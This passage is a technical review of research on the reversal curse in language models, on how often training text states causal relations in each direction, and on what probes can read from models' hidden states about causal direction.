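The original experiments mostly concern statements of identity, where "A is B" and "B is A" mean the same. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) defines the curse more generally. A model handles sentences of the form a R b but has difficulty with b R⁻¹ a, where R⁻¹ is the inverse of the relation R. If R is "causes", the model handles "a causes b" but has difficulty with "b is caused by a".

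### Why next-token training produces it

The training loss for a sentence "A is B" contains a term for the probability of B after "A is" but none for the probability of A after "B is", although the two are logically connected. In its description of earlier work, *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) states that the forward example does not directly reinforce the prediction needed to answer the reverse question.

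Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove a version of this for a network with a single layer. One can think of its weights as a table in which each entry says how strongly one concept suggests another as the answer. For one causal pair, the table has four entries, and x is the one needed for the converse statement:

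| | Given "accident" | Given "injury" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "accident" | 0 | x |
| Answer "injury" | 1 | 0 |

Training on "accident causes injury" raises the entry in the lower left. Many tables fit the training data, and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is low when a few underlying patterns generate all the entries. Here the norm is 1 + |x|, where x is the entry for answering "accident" when given "injury". The norm is smallest when x = 0, so training tends not to teach the network that reverse answer.

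Ma and colleagues then add statements that seem empty, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". In the table these turn the two zeros into ones, and the nuclear norm becomes √(5 − 2x + x²) for x up to 1. It is now smallest at x = 1, where both columns are identical and a single pattern produces the whole table. The converse has appeared without any training on it. (This is a simplified case with one pair, but the proof for many pairs has the same outcome.)

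The experiment used a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and 100 invented married couples. Trained only on "The husband of Alice is Bob", the model answered almost no questions about Bob's wife. When the training data also included statements like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", it answered about 50%. Other forms, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", did not help. The model also learned a wrong shortcut, which was to answer that Bob's wife is Bob.

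Accuracy also fell as names got longer, from close to 100% with single-token names to 10% with three-token names. Wang and Sun (2025) found a sharper contrast in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* They trained standard networks on many facts in both directions and on other facts in one direction only. When each person was a single abstract symbol, the networks learned to reverse the one-directional facts, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98 (1 means the correct answer always ranked first). When people had two-token names that overlapped, as first names and surnames do, accuracy was 0.0%.

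Wang and Sun explain this by how the network represents a person. It builds one representation from the tokens it reads and another when it has to produce the name as an answer, and nothing in training connects the two. The representations of people with overlapping names also interfere with each other, because a training update for one changes the other. A redesigned network that predicts whole concepts instead of tokens did learn to reverse facts, but the researchers had to specify where in the network the concepts were.

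### Attempts to remove the curse

The most direct remedy is to train on both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed except within chosen parts such as names. These models did much better on reversal tasks. The researchers argue that more ordinary text would not be enough, because a few items account for most mentions and most items are rare (Zipf's law), so even trillions of tokens leave many facts in only one order.

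Models can reverse statements that appear in their prompt, and Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used this ability in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They had a model write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training sentences, then added these to the training data. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, had scored near zero on the invented celebrities after further training on the original sentences alone. With the added data, it did almost as well as when it had all the original sentences in its prompt.

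Other methods change what the model has to predict. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two ways of training a model to fill in hidden parts of a sentence. One used BERT, which reads in both directions. The other used Gemma 3, which reads from left to right but received a copy of the sentence with gaps before the full one. On the celebrity facts, BERT scored 86.4% on the reverse questions and Gemma 45.0%, while ordinary next-token training stayed near zero. Both methods fell to 0% when training never hid the entity that the reverse question asks for.

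Even the successful models did not seem to store a fact and its converse as a single fact. Their internal representations of the two were far apart, and in Gemma a simple classifier could not distinguish the step from a fact to its converse from the step to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with the model storing the two directions separately, although they cannot rule out a more complicated link. Removing the reversal curse may therefore amount to teaching the model each fact twice, once in each direction.

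### Inverse relations after training on 46 million triples

Most of these experiments used small sets of invented facts. He, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, instead trained T5 and Llama 2 models on 46 million triples from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with inputs such as "Subject: Palaeontological Museum, Munich. Relation: architect. Object:". The largest model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 81.64% when recalling objects from the training triples.

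The reverse test used seven pairs of relations, including father/child, capital/capital of, and part of/has part, with 150 sampled triples for each. None of the inverse triples were in the data. As training went on, the models got steadily better at the original triples but hardly any better at the inverse ones. They improved more on inferences that combined two facts, such as a person's place of birth and the country that place is in.

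The questions may explain part of the weak result. A country contains thousands of places, so a model asked what France contains can give a correct answer that isn't the expected one. "Capital of" doesn't have this problem, but He and colleagues report results only for all seven pairs together. None of the relations is causal, but the problem would be just as serious for causal relations, since an injury, for example, can have many causes.

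### How far further training resembles pretraining

Berglund and colleagues trained existing models further because pretraining a large model would have cost too much. Both kinds of training use the same loss, and there is some evidence that the reversal curse also occurs in pretraining. They cite an analysis of pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters, which estimated how much each training example contributed to a given output. Examples that gave the information in the same order as the output had far more influence than those that gave it in reverse. They also asked GPT-4 about 1,000 celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but in only 33% of those cases could it name the celebrity when given the parent. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This result is only suggestive, since nobody outside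 OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text.

Models pretrained from scratch on controlled text have a similar problem. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes a model pretrained on synthetic data about 100,000 people until it could reproduce the facts almost perfectly. After it learned to answer questions about half of the people, it could answer almost none about the other half. It did better when the pretraining text stated each fact in different ways.

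In other respects, a short period of further training is a poor imitation of the original training, because the narrow range of text creates habits of its own. In Lampinen and colleagues' test, the model had to choose the correct celebrity from four names, so guessing would have scored 25%. It scored near zero because it always preferred names that had appeared at the end of training sentences, whatever the question. The format of the training text also matters. *From Style to Facts* (2025), a large study with Gemini 1.5 models, found that facts taught as questions and answers generalise much better than facts taught in documents.

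Invented facts are also isolated, while real ones are connected to much else the model has read. When Lampinen and colleagues used a hierarchy of made-up animals and objects modelled on real categories, ordinary further training did produce some correct reversals. They suggest that other facts in the hierarchy helped the model reach the reversed statements. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" might associate eagles with birds even if it never reads that eagles are birds.

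Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, measured how much such existing knowledge contributes. They took facts that models had learned in pretraining, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". They trained the models on the labels of some places and tested them on others. A model trained on the statement that the emblem of Paris is a crab should then predict a crab for Munich. How well the models predicted the new labels depended mainly on whether a simple classifier could read the original fact from the model's internal state before the new training. Across 70 relations, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven models, and between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for several other factors, including how accurately the model recalled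 the original facts.

A model has no background knowledge about "Event17", so experiments with numbered events show what it can learn from the sentences alone. They probably understate what it can do with a new fact about a familiar subject such as car accidents.

### What follows for "is caused by"

Suppose a model has read "car accident causes injury" many times but has never read the same fact in reverse order. The reversal experiments suggest that it would rate "injury is caused by car accident" no higher than "injury is caused by" followed by an unrelated event. This result would not mean that the model had failed to learn the original statement.

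A model that relies on the position heuristic and has mostly seen "car accident" before "injury" should prefer the false statement "car accident is caused by injury" to the true statement "injury is caused by car accident". Joshi and colleagues' model made this error with its numbered events. Its accuracy was 92.59% on active sentences but about 47% averaged over active and passive sentences. A researcher who tested it only on active sentences would have concluded that it had learned the causal relations. Scoring all four statements about a pair would have exposed the problem.

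The result can also depend on whether the question mentions both concepts. To assign a high probability to "injury is caused by car accident", a model has to get from "injury" to "car accident", which is the difficult direction. A question about whether car accidents cause injury or the other way round already contains both concepts, so a model that reasons in text can write down the statement it learned and then reverse it, which even small models do well. A current model may therefore answer such questions correctly and still give the reversed statement on its own a low probability. This reversal does not work when the question names only Tom Cruise's mother and asks for her son, because the model would have to produce his name before it could recall that she is his mother.

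Car accidents and injury are also a much more common pair than the ones in these experiments. If the training text states the relation in both directions often enough, the model can agree with "is caused by" without reversing the relation, so its agreement does not show that it can reverse one.

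## How often the training text states the relation

For most models, nobody outside the company can check how often the training text states a relation in each direction, because the text is secret. OLMo and BLOOM are exceptions. The research institute Ai2 published Dolma, the text it used to train OLMo, and the BigScience collaboration published ROOTS, the text it used to train BLOOM.

Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, used both collections to test whether language models are "causal parrots" that repeat causal claims from their training text. They took 1,900 causal relations from ConceptNet and 814 from CauseNet, a database of causal claims found on web pages, and made a reversed version of each. They also used six small causal graphs, mostly medical. They then counted how often the training text states each relation and compared the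 counts with the models' answers.

### Three ways of counting

The simplest method is to search the text for set phrases that state the relation. Feng and colleagues wrote 21 templates, such as "X causes Y", "Y is caused by X" and "the result of X is Y", and allowed for a few extra words. This undercounts, because most ways of saying that smoking causes cancer, such as "smokers are far more likely to develop tumours", fit none of the templates. It can also overcount, since "it is a myth that smoking causes lung cancer" contains a match. One template, "[cause] is impacted by [effect]", reverses cause and effect but still counts as a correct statement.

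A looser search requires the cause, a causal word and the effect in that order, with up to 32 other words in between. It misses every passive sentence that names the effect first, and it finds many passages that do not state the relation. When Feng and colleagues searched for "lung cancer", "causes" and "smoking", they found a passage that mentions types of lung cancer and continues, "The causes of lung cancer can be smoking". The words match the order of "lung cancer causes smoking", but "causes" is a noun, and the passage means that smoking can cause lung cancer.

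The remaining method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Feng and colleagues collected passages that mention X before Y and counted those whose embedding was close enough to that of "X causes Y". In principle this catches unusual wordings, but it could also count a true sentence as a reversed one. "Lung cancer is caused by smoking" and "lung cancer causes smoking" both mention lung cancer first, and their embeddings are probably close.

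The counts from Dolma differ enormously between methods:

| Search | ConceptNet, correct | ConceptNet, reversed | Ratio | CauseNet, correct | CauseNet, reversed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| set phrases | 41,407 | 3,410 | 12.1 | 949,427 | 107,070 | 8.9 |
| three expressions in order | 6,370,077 | 5,106,210 | 1.2 | 104,455,985 | 59,299,725 | 1.8 |
| embeddings, similarity above 0.9 | 16,246 | 14,255 | 1.1 | 814 | 801 | 1.0 |
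| embeddings, similarity above 0.95 | 352 | 166 | 2.1 | 142 | 112 | 1.3 |

The set phrases indicate direction most reliably, and Feng and colleagues relied mainly on them. In Dolma, "smoking causes lung cancer" has 13,652 such matches and "lung cancer causes smoking" has 99. Some of the 99 may be true sentences that matched the faulty template, or passages that mention the idea to reject it.

Feng and colleagues report that correct relations appear on average 12 times as often as incorrect ones across both collections. The ratio varies with the set of relations, from about 6 for CauseNet in ROOTS to 26 for the causal graphs in Dolma, and is 9 when all the matches are pooled. CauseNet favors relations that are stated often, because the researchers kept only those found in at least 100 web sources. The ConceptNet figures are a better guide to everyday facts.

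### What the counts imply

The training text therefore contains statistics about the whole triple as well as the pair. A model that only reproduced the frequencies for smoking would rate the true statement about 138 times as probable as the reversed one. It would get the relation and its direction right without causal reasoning. Guan and colleagues attributed GPT-2's failures to its reliance on frequency, but these counts suggest that relying on frequency causes errors mainly when a model uses the frequency of the pair instead of the triple.

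This depends on the text stating the relation, and for everyday facts it often barely does. The 1,900 ConceptNet relations average about 22 matches each in a collection of trillions of tokens, and a few very common relations account for many of those matches. When Feng and colleagues sorted the ConceptNet questions into nine groups by number of matches, questions in the middle group had five to seven matches each. People seldom write down what everybody knows, so a model has to combine different wordings of such relations or infer them from text that never states them outright.

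Embeddings can also lose the direction of a causal relation even when the text states it. The embeddings of "smoking causes lung cancer" and "lung cancer causes smoking" have a cosine similarity of 0.9886, where 1 means that the two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. The average over all the ConceptNet and CauseNet relations is 0.9685. The embeddings therefore preserve the link between smoking and lung cancer but almost lose which one causes the other, so it is hard to tell the true statement from the false one by embedding similarity. A classifier trained for the purpose might still recover the causal direction, because the embeddings are not identical. People suspect a similar loss when they say that a language model has learned only co-occurrence.

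### Accuracy and frequency

Feng and colleagues tested the models with questions such as "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" and "Does lung cancer cause smoking?". The model answered each question ten times, explaining its reasoning before ending with yes or no, and the majority answer counted. With three worked examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo was right on 70.5% of the ConceptNet questions and 70.9% of the CauseNet questions, where guessing gives 50%. BLOOM, with about as many parameters, scored 50.4% and 50.9%.

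The researchers then grouped the questions by number of set-phrase matches, averaged the accuracy in each group, and correlated the averages with the counts. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line, while Spearman's measures only how consistently accuracy rises with the count.

| Model and questions | Groups | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, causal graphs | 5 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
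| OLMo, ConceptNet | 9 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| OLMo, CauseNet | 21 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| BLOOM, causal graphs | 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| BLOOM, ConceptNet | 5 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| BLOOM, CauseNet | 16 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

Feng and colleagues call these strong positive correlations. The Spearman values mostly are, but averaging within groups makes them look much stronger than the link for individual relations. Suppose that a model is right on 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80% of the questions in five groups of equal size. The five averages rise in perfect order, so the correlation is 1. For a single question, which the model gets either right or wrong, the correlation between its group and the result is

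r = √(variance between groups ÷ total variance) = √(0.005 ÷ 0.21) ≈ 0.15

Both numbers describe the same data. Accuracy rises by 20 points from the rarest group to the most common, but the frequency of a particular relation is a poor guide to whether the model will get it right. The correlations are also unreliable because there are so few groups. A Spearman value of 0.90 on five groups means that one neighbouring pair is out of order, and a random ordering would produce a value at least that high one time in 24.

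Feng and colleagues do not say whether they grouped a reversed question, such as "Does lung cancer cause smoking?", by the count for the reversed statement (99) or for the correct one (13,652). They seem to have used the reversed statement, since the CauseNet groups start at zero matches although every relation in the sample has at least 100 web sources. If so, the answer would be no for most questions in the low-frequency groups and yes for most in the high-frequency groups.

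A model that tends to say yes would then do badly on the rare statements and well on the common ones, regardless of what it remembered. Both models have this tendency. The precision and recall reported in the paper imply that OLMo without examples said yes to 97% of the correct CauseNet questions and 80% of the reversed ones. BLOOM with three examples said yes to 72% of both the correct and the reversed ConceptNet questions, so it could not tell them apart, yet its accuracy on ConceptNet has a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with frequency. If the researchers did group the questions in this way, part of that correlation comes from the tendency to say yes.

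### When the text also states the reverse

Feng and colleagues expected a model to become less sure of a relation if its training text often states the reverse. For each relation, they divided the number of reversed statements by the number of correct ones, which gives 99 ÷ 13,652 ≈ 0.007 for smoking and lung cancer. They measured the model's confidence as the share of yes replies to the correct question.

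Confidence fell as the ratio rose, though less regularly than the strongest correlations suggest. For OLMo on ConceptNet, the Pearson correlation is −0.98, but there are four groups and the Spearman correlation is only −0.4. The linear trend depends on the group with the highest ratios, and the other groups are in no clear order. OLMo on CauseNet gives better evidence, with a Pearson correlation of −0.71 and a Spearman correlation of −0.51 across 18 groups.

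Even there, the cause is uncertain. The ratio can be high because reversed statements are common or because correct ones are rare, and a model should be less confident about relations that seldom appear in its training text. Some relations with high ratios may also hold in both directions. Separating these explanations requires keeping the number of correct statements fixed and varying only the reversed ones.

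### A hundred invented causes

Feng and colleagues did this with 100 invented causal relations between made-up words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They phrased the relations with the same templates as in the search, inserted the sentences into 100,000 documents from Dolma, and trained OLMo further on the result. In one series, each correct relation appeared 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. In two others, it appeared 1,000 times, and either its reverse or its negation ("X does not cause Y") appeared 0 to 1,000 times.

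Accuracy rose with every increase in the number of correct statements, with a correlation of 0.97, but the plotted values range only from about 0.44 to about 0.52. If the questions were split evenly between the two directions, as they were for the real relations, a thousand repetitions brought the model roughly to the level of guessing. So the experiment confirms that repeating correct statements improves accuracy, but the effect was small. One reason may be that the inserted sentences were unrelated to the documents around them, so the model had no other knowledge to connect them with.

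Confidence in the correct relation fell from about 0.24 to 0.20 as reversed statements became as common as correct ones, and to about 0.16 with negated statements. Here the number of correct statements stayed the same, so the contradicting sentences caused the fall. But the drop is small, and the model answered yes to a true statement less than a quarter of the time even when nothing contradicted it. This is hard to reconcile with the F1 of about 0.6 in the first series, and the paper does not explain the difference.

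*On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2025), the later published version of the study, concludes that models recognise causal relations that are frequent in their training data but have limited ability to generalise to new or rare ones. The models' difficulty with the invented relations fits this conclusion, although the tests on those relations measure the effect of a short period of further training more than the effect of pretraining.

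Exposure to a causal statement in training matters less when the prompt contains the statement. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared causal statements that occur in the Pile with statements that do not and found no benefit from exposure alone. The task was to read a text and decide whether it states a causal relation and in which direction, so the model did not have to recall the relation from training.

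### Pair counts and factual answers

The correlations cannot show whether a model relies on the triple or on the pair, because concepts whose relation is often stated also often appear together. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to separate these influences for facts such as (Paris, capital of, France). Changing the training text and retraining the model would be the direct method, but it is too expensive, so they compared matched cases. For example, they kept the subject and wording the same and measured how much more often the model answered with the object that most often shares a sentence with the subject than with the second most frequent one.

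They tested 32 models of the BERT type and measured three influences that correspond to terms in the formulas above:

- whether the exact sentence occurred in the training text (a stored triple)
- whether the object is the one that most often appears with this wording, whatever the subject (a word that suits one side of a relation)
- whether the object is the one that most often appears with this subject, whatever the relation (pair co-occurrence)

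The last of these needed sentences in which the most frequent object is wrong. Elazar and colleagues therefore wrote 194 "anti-patterns", which keep the type of answer but change the relation, for example from "X worked for Y" to "X acquired Y". This is the same idea as the 2020 relation test, with harder alternatives than a random relation. In one of their examples, a model completes "Paris is not the capital of" with "France". In another, the model's answer changes with the relation, from "Apple" for the company that Safari is a product of to "Boeing" for the company that Safari was sold to.

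The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Model | Exact sentence | Wording and object | Subject and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| 25 retrained copies of BERT-base, average | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT, four sizes | 4.24 to 6.32 | 3.10 to 8.15 | 13.95 to 16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

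In BERT, an object was 18 to 20 percentage points more likely to become the answer if it was the one that co-occurred most often with the subject. In untrained models with random parameters, the effect was less than half a point. Co-occurrence therefore influences the answers, but it is far from a full explanation, since the effect would be 100 points in a model that always followed it. The effect in BERT also varied by relation, from 0.01 points for a person's occupation to 57.7 for a product's manufacturer. RoBERTa's answers depended much more on the wording.

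The exact sentence may have had a small effect because the models stored few sentences word for word, or because they had learned the fact well enough to give the same answer in a wording they had not read. The method also assumes that the researchers accounted for everything that affects both the counts and the answers, which they acknowledge they cannot test. None of the relations they discuss is causal, and the models are small and old. The result is still the clearest evidence here that pair counts can override the stated relation.

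### Pair counts and internal structure

Frequency also leaves traces inside a model. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations that a model handles with a simple calculation. While a model processes "France", its internal state is a long list of numbers s. For some relations, one matrix W and one vector b turn that list into the state o from which the model produces the answer:

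o ≈ W s + b

The same W and b work for every country, so they represent the relation "capital of" rather than the fact about France. To measure how good such a representation is, the researchers used it to edit the state for one subject and checked whether the model then gave another subject's answer. They did this for 24 factual relations in two OLMo models at eight points in their training, and in the older GPT-J.

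The success of the edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object had appeared together in the text read so far. The correlation was weaker for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Nearly perfect representations appeared once a relation's subject-object pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. It made no difference whether the model reached that number early or late in training.

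A model can also know facts without such a representation. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given a few examples, but the edits worked in 44% of cases. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in its training text.

Merullo and colleagues counted how often two terms appear together as a stand-in for how often the text states the fact connecting them. They cite earlier work that found this quite accurate, and it is reasonable for France and Paris, since a text that mentions both is often about the capital. For a causal relation, however, the count does not distinguish cause from effect, because "car accident causes injury" and "injury causes car accident" add to it equally.

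### The frequency of each name

Even how often each concept appears on its own can make a model treat equivalent statements differently. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) tested OLMo on relations that hold equally in both directions. Ai2's *Olmo and equivalent facts* (2025) gives the example "Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raúl Maradona", which states the same fact when the names are swapped. OLMo was more likely to accept the version that begins with the more common name, and the gap largely disappeared when both names were common. Models from the Llama and Qwen families, whose training text is not public, showed the same asymmetry.

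If this carries over to causal statements, a model may prefer "injury is caused by car accident" to "car accident causes injury", or the reverse, only because one concept is more common than the other. It would also score the false statement that begins with the common concept too highly. This preference for a particular opening cancels when a researcher scores all four statements about a pair.

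## What models represent internally

A trained classifier might find information inside a language model that is hard to see, just as it might recover causal direction from two nearly identical embeddings. Researchers record the numbers a model computes while processing a text, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to extract one piece of information from them.

### What a probe can show

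Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. In GPT-J the list has 4,096 numbers. A common type of probe takes a weighted sum of them and turns it into a probability:

P(yes) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w and b are the numbers the probe learns, and σ is a function that maps any number to a number between 0 and 1. Training the probe does not change the language model. To probe for causal direction, a researcher could collect the hidden states for many true and reversed statements, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, note that researchers usually interpret high probe accuracy as evidence that the language model learned the task as a by-product of pretraining.

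However, the probe itself may have learned the relation. With 4,096 weights and a few hundred examples, it can fit almost any labels. Researchers therefore train the same probe on random labels, for instance by giving each pair of concepts a random label that stays the same in training and testing. If the probe scores 0.95 with the real labels and 0.65 with the random ones, only the difference of 0.30 is evidence about the model.

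A probe can also read information that the model never uses. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that readable structure in a model's activations need not be what produces its answers. To find out, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. One way is to erase the direction v that the probe relies on (scaled to length 1):

h′ = h − (v · h) v

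If removing a direction from a model's hidden states leaves its answers unchanged, the model was probably not using that direction. Another test, activation patching, copies the hidden state from one prompt into the model while it processes another. For example, if the state from "car accident causes" makes the model complete a different sentence with "injury", that state contains information that influences the answer.

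### Stories that contradict common sense

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ziyi Ding and Xiao-Ping Zhang compared what a probe can read from a model with what the model answers. They used CLadder, a set of causal questions that Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2023. It has 10,000 questions, according to Jin's thesis, *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025). *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes each item as a combination of a causal graph of yes-or-no variables, a query about the graph, an answer calculated by a program, and a template that puts everything into ordinary language. A query might ask whether smokers fall ill more often, what would happen if everyone smoked, or whether a particular smoker would have stayed healthy without smoking.

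Some CLadder stories agree with common sense, some use invented words, and some contradict common sense, for instance by describing a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A model that ignores such a story and answers from what it learned in pretraining will get the question wrong.

For each pair of things, Ding and Zhang asked whether the first causes the second and whether the second causes the first. They trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, using only stories that agree with common sense, and tested it on 80 items that contradict common sense. They determined the model's own answer by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token.

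Ding and Zhang count eight instruction-tuned models, but their tables list nine: seven sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a Mistral model and a DeepSeek model. In every model, the probe recovered the answer supported by the story with at least 0.969 accuracy, while the accuracy of the yes-or-no answers was between 0.350 and 0.525. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models represent the right answer internally but rely on common sense when they reply.

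The models' yes-or-no answers in this comparison seem to have had little to do with the stories. Two models answered "Yes" to all 80 items, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered "Yes" to only 19%. The scores are also not evidence that the models fell back on common sense. The right answers to these items contradict common sense by design, so a model that always followed common sense would score near 0, and these models scored near 0.5. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.500 on the items that contradict common sense and 0.537 on those that agree with it.

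The probe could also have scored well by detecting which direction a question asks about, regardless of the story. It was apparently scored on both directions of each item, since an accuracy such as 0.994 is 159 out of 160, while the yes-or-no accuracies are fractions of 80. The shuffled-label control does not rule out this shortcut, because it gave both directions of a pair the same arbitrary label and so tested whether the probe could memorise pairs. With these labels, the probe averaged between 0.64 and 0.69. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their direction label is partly confounded with the format of the question, and they base their claim on a stricter test.

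### Direct cause, common cause and correlation

In the stricter test, the correct answer depended on how the text related two things, a and b. Ding and Zhang wrote six groups of 24 items and asked whether a causes b. In some groups a directly causes b, and in others a third thing causes both, or a and b merely occur together. Two of the groups give the same statistics about a and b, and only a statement about what happens when someone intervenes shows whether a is a direct cause.

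| What the text describes | Does a cause b? | "Yes" answers by the model | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct cause, without causal words | yes | 24 of 24 | 1.000 |
| common cause | no | 0 of 24 | 1.000 |
| correlation only | no | 0 of 24 | 1.000 |
| causal words that conflict with the evidence | no | 0 of 24 | 1.000 |
| direct cause, matched statistics | yes | 24 of 24 | 1.000 |
| common cause, matched statistics | no | 0 of 24 | 1.000 |

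These results are for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and the Mistral model did equally well. Co-occurrence of a and b could not produce them, because the two appear together in every group. The model answered every item correctly, so this test shows no gap between the probe and the answers, although Ding and Zhang write that the gap survives it. The test is better evidence that a model can distinguish a cause from a correlation when the text makes the difference clear.

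The result depends on the wording and on the probe's training data. With an earlier set of templates, the probe classified all 20 common-cause items and 11 of 20 correlation items as direct causes. Ding and Zhang attribute these errors to ambiguous templates. With terser wording, the Mistral model answered "Yes" to every correlation item, while the probe still gave the right answer. When they trained the probe without the two matched groups, its accuracy on the matched direct causes fell to 0.083, although the model's own answers remained correct.

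### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Ding and Zhang tried both erasing and copying in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They first found the direction in which the hidden states of paired questions ("does c cause e?" and "does e cause c?") differ most. Erasing this direction at the last layer shrank the difference between the model's next-token probabilities for the two questions by 96.3%. Erasing a random direction had no effect.

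This shows that the direction affects the output, but not that it represents causal direction. It was chosen because it separates the two prompts, so removing it just before the model produces its output would make the outputs similar whatever it represented. LEACE, a different method that erases everything a linear probe could use to predict the label, reduced the difference in the output by only 21.6%, so most of that difference may come from something other than the label.

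Pushing the hidden state along the same direction hardly changed the accuracy of the yes-or-no answers. Copying a whole hidden state had more effect. The researchers took 42 items that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the last-layer state with one from a commonsense item that it had answered correctly. The model then got 24 of the 42 right, compared with 13 when the state came from a random other item and none when it was the item's own. Because the copied state came from a different story, the model may have given the answer to that story. The experiment therefore does not establish that the model had already worked out the right answer to the original question.

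### The effect of the answer format

Accuracy depended heavily on how the question was asked. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.263 on the plain question "Did c cause e?" and 0.988 when it had to choose between two arrows, c → e and e → c, labelled A and B. It scored 0.588 and 0.713 in two other formats. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 0.688 on the plain question but only 0.237 when asked about a "real" cause, possibly because the word "real" led it to answer about the actual world instead of the story.

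The correct arrow was always option A, so a model that always chose A would have scored 1.000. Other tests shuffle the options to prevent this. A preference for A probably doesn't fully explain the score of 0.988, because the same model scored only 0.375 when options A and B were "Yes" and "No" and A was again always correct. Still, the 0.988 is hard to interpret without a version of the test that swaps the options.

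The low score on the plain question has a similar problem, because the right answer was always "Yes" and the score only measures how often the model said it. A version of the model without instruction tuning scored 0.312 on this question for stories that contradict common sense and 0.388 for stories that agree with it. The clash with common sense therefore accounts for little of the failure in that version, and a general tendency to say "No" could explain much of the rest.

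A few worked examples with written reasoning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 0.113 to 0.787 in the version that asked about a real cause. Ding and Zhang attribute the gain to a rule that the examples taught the model. As with perplexity and prompting, a wrong answer in one format is weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

### How far the result reaches

If the probe reads causal direction in general, it should still work when the wording changes. Ding and Zhang tested this with five wordings of the same 80 items, including a passive one and a Chinese one. Probes scored at least 0.95 when trained and tested on the same wording, but averaged 0.672 when tested on a different one. A probe trained on the passive version scored 0.500 on the original wording, which is chance. Much of what the probe learned was therefore specific to the wording, whereas a representation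 of the relation itself should carry over between converse statements, such as a statement and its passive version.

A probe trained on CLadder also transferred to CounterBench, a set of causal questions with invented words. It scored 0.844 and 0.913 on two groups of items at a layer the researchers chose after seeing the results, but 0.506 and 0.606 at the layer they used for several other tests.

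The samples are small, with 80 items in the main comparison and 20 to 30 per condition in several controls. Ding and Zhang also list as a limitation that all their models are instruction-tuned. An appendix adds two Qwen2.5 models without instruction tuning, whose yes-or-no answers also scored close to 0.5 while the probe scored at least 0.994. The other tests use tuned models almost exclusively.

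For the question of what models learn from training text, the more important limit of CLadder stories that contradict common sense is that the prompt describes the causal relation. *METER* (2026) distinguishes contextual causal reasoning, which draws conclusions from a given text, from commonsense causal reasoning, which relies on what the model already knows. These stories test the first kind. A model that solves them has tracked a relation described in the prompt, but this does not show whether it stored "car accident causes injury" as a causal relation during pretraining.

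### How models store particular relations

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) studies facts a model has already learned and represents each relation with one matrix W and one vector b. Merullo and colleagues used this method to study pretraining frequency. Hernandez and colleagues calculated W and b from eight examples of a relation, such as which instrument a musician plays, rather than training them as a probe. They measured how the model's output state changes when the subject's state changes slightly, and averaged the results over the examples.

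They then tested whether the model really computes the relation in this way. If it does, inverting the matrix should show how to change a subject so that the model gives another answer:

new s = s + W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Here s is the state for Miles Davis, o is the state that leads to "trumpet", and o′ is the state that leads to "guitar". After the edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar". This test avoids the main weakness of probes because it changes the hidden state and measures the effect.

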